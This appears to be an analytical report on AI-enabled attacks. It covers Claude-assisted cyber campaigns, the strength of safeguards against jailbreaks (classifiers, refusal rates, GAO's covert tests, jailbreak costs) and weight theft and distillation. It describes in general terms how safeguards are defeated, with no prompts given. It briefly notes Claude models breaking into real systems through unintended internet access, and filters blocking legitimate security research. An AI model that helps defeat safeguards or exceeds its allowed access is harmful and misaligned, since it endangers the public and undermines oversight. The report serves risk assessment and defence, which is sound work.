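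| Attacker | What Claude did | What people did | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group (GTG-20006) | Researched targets, helped run phishing, acted inside networks, sorted stolen data and altered malware that security products had detected | Chose each target and refined the workflows | Theft of email from at least eight organisations, drone technology and more than 300,000 national identity records |
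| Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group (GTG-50014) | Explored victims' systems, wrote and ran programs, and copied data | Set general goals and demanded payment | Theft of over a terabyte of data from one company, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates (GTG-10007) | Searched security products for unknown flaws and surveyed foreign government networks | Built the workflows and took part in intrusions | Theft of student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |
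| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Tested many targets in parallel and exploited weaknesses | Chose the targets and sought payment | Theft of AI access keys, and of about 26 gigabytes of data from an earlier victim |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | Helped write attack software and a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets and published the data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and theft of party donor and member records |

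The Russian campaign was the most extensive. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure covers every organisation the group targeted, including those it had only planned to attack or had explored from outside. Anthropic's findings are consistent with public reports that link the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. AI mainly helped the operator work faster.

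The criminal cases show how one operator can attack many victims at once. Affiliates of ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

The evidence about beginners is much weaker. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but few of the people it describes were clearly unskilled. The two undergraduates were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The hacktivist built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records to look up people linked to a political movement. That is a lot of work for one person, but nobody knows how much of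 it the hacktivist could have done without Claude.

Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. This is fair if it means the general type of attack, since most began with stolen passwords or known weaknesses. But the hacktivist entered at least four websites through a flaw that nobody had documented, and one of the Chinese group's workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Models were already helping attackers find new weaknesses, even though none of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's stronger Mythos or Fable models.

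### How far this is from catastrophe

Most documented cases are far below catastrophic scale. Anthropic reports no deaths and no shutdown of an essential service in any of its cyber cases. The Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from one break-in, at most 0.25% of the $1 billion threshold in California's definition. ShinyHunters affiliates came closest to a physical threat when they claimed they could control the home electric car chargers of an energy company's customers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the claim was true.

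The main incident reports come from the developers themselves. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and it chose its most notable cases to report. It also benefits if readers believe that its models are powerful and that it catches the people who misuse them. Some outside evidence supports its account. In July 2026, Microsoft had already described the method the Russian group used to reach hotel guests. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines may never appear in any developer's report.

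Britain's NCSC, which doesn't sell AI models, has also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine security testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, they exploit old weaknesses and gain no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before, but their attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, this fits better with the idea that models help attackers do more of what they already did than with the idea that models turn beginners into experts.

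Recent attacks on governments are harder to judge. On 26 November, an attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and online welfare and pension services went offline as a precaution. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled but didn't explain what the AI had done (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The department kept paying benefits and had no evidence that customers' data had been lost (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

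If the payments had stopped for several weeks, millions of people could have struggled to buy food. So an attack on such a department could do severe harm even if the attackers used only familiar methods. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC said in a November report that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028.

### Do defenders gain as much?

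A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. This is the main argument that defenders will gain at least as much as attackers. Once the company repairs the flaw and customers install the update, every attacker has to look for another one. Defenders can also examine their own code and network plans, which outsiders usually can't see. Developers can give defenders the strongest models first. Anthropic already lets approved security workers use Claude for some work it blocks for other people.

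There is some evidence that this works. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Hacktron's break-in, for example, led OpenAI to close a gap that criminals might have found later. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a British government programme to explore how frontier models can help protect public services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC expects AI to eventually become the best defence against attacks by AI agents, but says such programmes will need time to mature.

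However, finding flaws faster helps only if people also fix them faster. Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days, but some old systems can't be updated. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports from the NCSC's annual review that the energy industry still has equipment its makers never meant to connect to the internet. In the same review, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. A better tool for finding unknown flaws would do little for an organisation that hasn't dealt with the problems it already knows about.

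Attackers can also use models to evade some of the defenders' detection tools. When a security product detected the Russian group's malware, AI agents kept changing and retesting it until the product no longer recognised it. Anthropic says skilled attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can develop and install them. Security teams can still look for suspicious behaviour, which is harder to disguise than a file.

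No human or AI defender responded to the attacks in any of the published range tests, so the results don't show whether a company with its own AI defender would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI plans to add active defences to future tests.

Whether models help attackers more than defenders will probably depend on the organisation. A large software company with good security staff may well become safer, while a small hospital with old machines may become easier to attack and stay that way for years. Average security matters less than the security of the weakest essential services. If 90 of 100 water companies used AI to repair their systems, average security would improve greatly, but one group could still attack the other ten at the same time.

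## How well do safeguards on deployed models hold?

The Active Site trial with novices and AISI's Zero Energy tests both used models with important safeguards switched off. Their results show what the models can do, but members of the public get models with several layers of protection.

Safeguards are usually strongest against requests for help with biological weapons, where an expert now needs hours instead of minutes to bypass those on the best-defended models. Safeguards against other harmful requests are often much easier to bypass, and AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

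### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training stops people who ask openly and give up when refused. It works less well against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting help that the safeguards should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a Claude model protected only by refusal training refused just 14 per cent of the jailbreak attempts in one of Anthropic's tests.

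Newer models resist jailbreaks better. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can keep trying, and if each disguised request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who sent 20 would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, in data from a public competition, models' general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

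Refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask, such as a doctor who wants to know how a toxin damages nerves. OpenAI says Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. According to OpenAI's system card, the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A biologist flagged by mistake would therefore lose help that other users still get.

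### Classifiers on requests and answers

Classifiers are programs that scan conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic builds one from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. A language model writes examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. The company can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the classifier. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer before it was complete.

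Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. Such a method would be especially useful to novices, who need help at many steps and often can't tell when an answer is wrong. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

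That prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system, which refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test. It raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The long human test and the small rise in refusals of ordinary requests are both encouraging, but the first result comes from the prototype and the second from the later system.

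*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers that evaluates each answer together with its question. The older design evaluated answers without the question, a weakness testers had learned to exploit. To save computing, the new design runs a lightweight check of the model's internal activity on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent, to a full classifier.

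The table compares four designs that paid testers attacked. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to at least six of eight weapons questions. A universal jailbreak did so for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers | Ordinary requests refused | Added computing, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
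| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design clearly saves a lot of computing, but it is less certain that it is more secure than the older one, because the testers found so few flaws. If it were no more secure, they would find about four flaws in 198,000 attempts on average, but would find one or none about one time in nine.

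A zero in the table also means only that the paid testers failed. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

An attacker who gets past a classifier may receive worse advice. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent when testers used two jailbreaks. This drop in accuracy helps most against novices. Cunningham and colleagues don't rely on it, because the gap between the two jailbreak results suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

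### What the filters cost biologists and security researchers

The final design refuses one ordinary request in 2,000, well below the rate that Sharma and colleagues reported. But Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, and their version already refused almost as few ordinary requests as the final one, so the new architecture may explain only a small part of the drop in refusals.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about viruses. If one request in 500 came from a biologist and the filter refused a quarter of those, these refusals would make up only 0.05 per cent of all requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their low-compute check, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the full classifier did, but they don't report how often the finished system refuses working biologists.

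Safeguards can also block legitimate security research. thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's filters block requests to look for flaws in compiled programs, which a computer can run but which don't include the readable source code. Attackers look for flaws this way more often than defenders do, but a hospital's security team may have no other way to examine software the hospital has bought.

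Anthropic said the filters on Opus 5 would trigger 85 per cent less often than the earlier ones. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the trigger rate fell from 42 to 5 per cent. So the earlier filters had interrupted a lot of work that Anthropic later decided it could allow.

### Watching accounts and checking identities

Developers also look for patterns across conversations. Someone could spread a weapons project over forty questions that each look harmless, but a reviewer who sees all forty may recognise the project. Anthropic's risk report lists this offline monitoring among the company's protections, along with access controls, threat intelligence and rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

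Monitoring often catches a user only after the model has answered. Attackers are also so rare that false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a system catches that person but wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. It would flag about 100 innocent people for every attacker. Banning everyone flagged would cut off many researchers, so the company needs people to review the cases, which takes time.

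A ban also achieves little if the person can open another account. The operator of the platform that gave life scientists unauthorised access to Claude returned within days of being banned. Identity checks make returning harder and let a company offer more to people it trusts, as Anthropic does in biology.

Identity checks cannot establish what someone intends to do. Zhang's radicalised microbiologist would have a real name, a real university and a good reason to ask about pathogens. An honest scientist at a small institute unknown to the company may wait weeks for approval or fail to get it. The checks are probably most effective against people with no connection to biology, who also have the most to gain from basic help.

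### Limiting who gets the strongest version

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers, with different access for different users.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with restrictions. People can use it for defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocks requests to create attack tools, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Trusted users in a programme called Daybreak will eventually get broader access.

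Withholding a model gives stronger protection than releasing it with filters, because a jailbreak may get past the filters but can't give users of a weaker model the stronger one's abilities. This benefit lasts only until a rival releases a similar model. AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to those for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 was already publicly available.

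Access restrictions also disadvantage defenders who don't qualify. Axios reported that both companies were working to get their models to federal agencies. A small water company is less likely to get access early, even though its systems may be in worse condition.

### Repairing a safeguard that has failed

Developers pay outsiders to attack their systems so they can block new jailbreaks before criminals find them. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

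Citing OpenAI's system card, the security company Penligent reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar methods. For Astra, OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests to check whether old weaknesses have returned.

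Blocking jailbreaks one by one is useful because attackers share them, and a shared method may soon stop working, but it doesn't remove the underlying weakness. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's work with government testers uncovered a jailbreak so severe that the company restructured its whole system of safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI compared two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert used a publicly known method to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Defeating the second model's took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

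This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but they haven't improved for every system or subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

AISI's experts sometimes have help that a real attacker would lack, so an outsider would probably need more time. For tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, for example, the company gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some protections, and the written reasoning of its monitoring programs. A state service could easily spend more than seven hours, though, and once one person has found a jailbreak, others can copy it until the company notices.

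*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would spend to jailbreak different models. FAR.AI automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, looking for a combination that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, the estimated cost of finding one was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

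FAR.AI's and AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol seem to conflict because the two tested different things. FAR.AI mostly recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts looked for new ones. Before releasing the model, OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that AISI had reported. Sol may therefore be well protected against someone who copies methods from a forum but still vulnerable to a skilled team. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tested 500 expert-guided combinations of techniques alongside 1,000 random ones. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

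The difference between companies' safeguards matters because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. If one chatbot costs $14,000 to break and another costs $58, the first company's safeguards mainly keep attackers from abilities that the second company's model lacks.

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worth having because they delay the spread of dangerous abilities. This delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", gives defenders time to repair software and governments time to prepare, but whether it is useful depends on what they do with that time.

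### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that the investigators asked two of the chatbots to help plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to help plan an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage.

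GAO investigators got usable information for an attack from each of four chatbots in less than 12 hours, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four chatbots' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the information through research, visits to possible targets and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

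GAO judged the attack plans largely viable, though they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and the wrong date for an event the attack was meant to coincide with. GAO did not test whether an attack would succeed.

Account monitoring did little to stop the investigators. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A real attacker could have copied the answers before they were removed.

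GAO ran each test only once. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between chatbots. The results are still strong evidence of a general weakness. If each chatbot had only a 10 per cent chance of failing under this much effort, and the failures were independent, all four would fail about one time in 10,000.

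The tests provide much weaker evidence about uplift. GAO states that the information wasn't new and that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. But no comparison group planned the same attacks with an ordinary search engine, and GAO said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. Anthropic objected to the missing comparison, and OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators'. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

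The companies also said that their safeguards had improved since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that the investigators used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Google pointed out that these were earlier models. In a letter quoted by Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results.

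According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, responded that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid American accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but a paid American account can still belong to a terrorist.

OpenAI did the most to support its claim of improvement. It reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had broken its policies, and Astra refused the requests that led to them. An OpenAI spokesperson also stressed that the tested version was an older one, in a statement quoted by Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

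Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the rerun. It also tested Astra on a fixed list of requests written for the old model. A person Astra refused would reword the request and try again, as GAO's investigators did, so the rerun is weak evidence of how long Astra would keep refusing.

GAO's results do not carry over directly to biological weapons, because both scenarios involved conventional attacks. Much of the information used to plan a conventional attack, such as a hotel's location or a conference's date, also has innocent uses, which makes it hard to filter. Anthropic built its classifiers to recognise material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AISI's figures suggest that biological protections are much harder to defeat than most others. A covert test of biological requests might therefore have produced quite different results.

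### Using somebody else's access

Bans, identity checks and regional limits all depend on the person using an account being the customer the developer knows about. A reseller buys access and sells it to other people. A relay network lets people in countries where the developer doesn't offer its models send requests through accounts elsewhere. The developer sees a single customer, but dozens of people with different purposes may be using the account, and if it is banned, they can all move to another one.

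Criminals can also steal an API key, a code that lets software use a paid account. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group stole such keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks. They used it to break into a French retail chain and probe another company. The account belonged to an earlier victim, so checking its owner's identity would have revealed nothing suspicious.

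Other attackers look for AI systems that organisations have left open to the internet. The security company Symantec set up a decoy and recorded more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Most were attempts to explore the system, try stolen keys or find exposed settings, so the figure isn't a count of successful attacks. But one operator sent the decoy full instructions for an agent that would search for targets, break into them and steal data, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

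The attacker's gain depends on what the victim was running. If an exposed gateway leads to a company's paid account with OpenAI or Anthropic, the requests still pass through the developer's classifiers, and the attacker mainly gains anonymity and free computing. If the victim hosts an open-weight model on its own server, the victim may be the only one able to notice the misuse, perhaps when an unexpectedly large bill arrives.

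## What changes when model weights are stolen?

Bans, classifiers and account monitoring cannot stop a thief who has copied the weights from using the model, whereas a ban can cut off an attacker who uses somebody else's account.

### What the thief gains and lacks

Some thieves might not need to retrain the model to remove its refusals, because they could steal a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards and already answers harmful requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that developers keep such versions. Anthropic used one of Mythos Preview in a virology trial to measure the model's capabilities.

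The timing of a theft matters too. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A thief who took it in the first week would have had more than a month to look for flaws in other companies' software before those companies knew such a model existed.

Attackers can also use a stolen copy to develop jailbreaks for the deployed model. Trying thousands of jailbreaks on the developer's service risks a ban, but the developer can't monitor a private copy. A prompt that defeats the copy's refusals may work on the deployed model too, although it would still have to get past the developer's classifiers.

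The thief doesn't get the developer's later improvements, so the copy gradually falls behind the best models, but it doesn't become less dangerous in itself. A model that could help a biologist make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2030, unless governments have built better defences by then.

The thief also lacks the software that lets a model search, run programs and work for hours on one task. This was a bigger obstacle a year ago. The espionage group GTG-1002 had to build such software itself, but Anthropic says publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of it.

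Computing power is a more serious limit. If each copy of a stolen model needs a server that rents for $30 an hour, a small gang could run one copy all day for $720, but a thousand copies at once would cost $720,000 a day. A state with its own data centres could run that many, so it would gain more from the same theft than a gang would.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The study identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It divides attackers into five classes by resources and sets out a security level to stop each class.

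| Class of attacker | Rough size of the operation | Level designed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state services in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
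| The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each kind of attack. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

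An attacker who can try many routes can still have a good chance of getting in, even if each route is unlikely to work. Someone with ten independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance, would get in about 89 per cent of the time if nobody noticed the failures. Developers therefore need defences on every route, and several layers on the important ones.

Many of the measures are ordinary good practice. RAND's priorities included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and paying outsiders to try to steal them. It also recommended confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor works on it. None of these measures was widely used in 2024, although RAND thought companies could adopt them all within a year. Some measures against the most capable states were not yet feasible.

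RAND offers the levels as guidelines, not as a standard that companies must meet. Two competent assessors could therefore assign the same company different levels, particularly if it had strong controls on its staff but weak ones on its suppliers.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. If the rating is right, the two companies can probably stop most criminals but not a serious effort by a capable state.

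Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, supported the rating on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories could do much more and that somebody should require them to. Her comment supports tougher rules but is not separate evidence of the companies' security level.

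Better evidence comes from Anthropic itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers that combine several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop such attackers yet. The admission about its own security is credible because a company has little reason to understate it. The claim about competitors is harder to check, and it makes Anthropic's position look better.

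The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may explain why the rating is "at or just below" level 3, because RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates. A company could keep out every crime syndicate and still fall short of level 3 if one trusted engineer could steal the weights. Insiders may also include people outside the developer's own staff, since the models run partly in data centres that other companies own.

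Anthropic lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone can access the weights and limits on how much data can leave its systems. The data limits work because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a thief could send out only one gigabyte an hour without setting off an alarm, copying the model would take about six weeks, which gives defenders time to notice. In the public version of the report, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. This avoids helping attackers, but outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

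Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies and because models are improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to buy unmonitored access or to copy a model by training another on its answers.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder has stolen a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began offering them only to approved researchers.

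The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Stealing weights leaves the original in place, and a state that had a copy would want to keep it secret. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get an API key. This route to its models had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two. The Next Web reports that nobody took any weights, and that Anthropic closed the route the day it found out.

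Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another failure that began at an outside company, where a misconfigured test environment gave Claude models internet access, which they used to break into real systems. Neither incident exposed weights, but both suggest that suppliers can be a weak point even when a developer's core network is secure.

### Which models need which level

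Google recommends a minimum security level for each of its capability thresholds. It follows RAND's goals for each level but not necessarily RAND's specific measures.

| Threshold | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
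| Cyber attacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Accelerating AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models and other dangerous abilities |
| Automating AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing could quickly go far beyond the other thresholds |

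Google added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as checks for tampering with training data, mock attacks by skilled teams and a round-the-clock response service. At level 3, Google suggests further measures so that no one can access the weights alone. Level 4 isolates the weights more thoroughly and strengthens the data centres that hold them.

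A company at or just below level 3 would probably meet the recommendation for all three misuse thresholds, but it would fall short for a model that could automate AI research. So whether the Financial Times' rating is alarming depends partly on whether Google is right to recommend only level 2+ for models that could help with weapons.

For biological weapons, Google's reasoning is weaker if a terrorist cell could get a copy of the model from a more capable thief. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the model, and one stolen copy in five eventually becomes public. The yearly chance of a theft that leads to public release would then be 2 per cent, even if no terrorist ever tried to steal the model.

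A state that stole a model would have good reasons not to let it spread. Publishing the model would reveal the theft, give away an advantage and help terrorists who might attack the state itself. But the state might not be able to keep its copy safe. The more ministries and contractors use the model, the more people can copy it again, and their security may be worse than the laboratory's. The US National Security Agency (NSA) failed to keep some of its own hacking tools safe. A group called the Shadow Brokers took them and published them in 2017, and other attackers soon used one of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

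Criminals might also release a model they didn't want to use. If extortionists such as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole a model's weights and the developer refused to pay, they could publish the weights to make the next victim take the threat more seriously. The extra measures in level 2+ should help against these groups, so the risk of such a release is a stronger argument for meeting Google's recommendation than for raising it. The risk of a leak from a state is an argument for level 4, because level 3 isn't designed to stop states.

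For cyber attacks, Google accepts that states might steal the model but expects defenders to adapt. A developer whose model is stolen still has it, and could use it to find and repair the flaws that the thief would exploit. This works only if the developer knows about the theft and the owners of vulnerable systems act quickly.

As with safeguards, Google may accept a lower level of security if it matches that of other models with similar abilities, because a thief could steal a less protected model instead.

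### Copying abilities without the weights

A company can also obtain some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers often do this legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to distill a model without permission, usually through fake accounts. It accuses seven Chinese laboratories of running such campaigns and gives volumes for five of the laboratories.

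| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

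Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured, with nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day. The totals for the other companies aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

Some exchanges never became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, then saved at least some of the exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

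These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and they rest largely on account records that only Anthropic can see. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to specific laboratories with high confidence. But a reseller network can carry traffic for several customers at once, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it linked to Alibaba. It is therefore easier to establish that large-scale copying took place than exactly how much of it each company did.

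Even the smallest total, Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges, is large by Anthropic's standard. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on coding, cyber attack or biology tests. Xiaomi's total is about forty times that number, although volume alone doesn't show that its models improved.

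Anthropic's most worrying claim is that distillation transfers general reasoning ability. In its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. A filter that blocks every question about viruses would therefore not stop a distiller from copying the reasoning that makes a model good at virology, and the copy would lack the original model's safeguards.

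Filters still make some abilities harder to copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cyber skills, gave up because the safeguards made the results worse, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic also shortens and rewrites some of the reasoning users can see, to make it less useful for training. In its tests, this clearly reduced how much copying helped with coding and cyber attacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the method is not yet highly robust against attempts to get around it.

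Distillation gives a copier less than stealing the weights would. The copier must already have a capable model and the computing power to train it, and can learn only from the outputs users can see. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model, including abilities the developer had decided not to offer.

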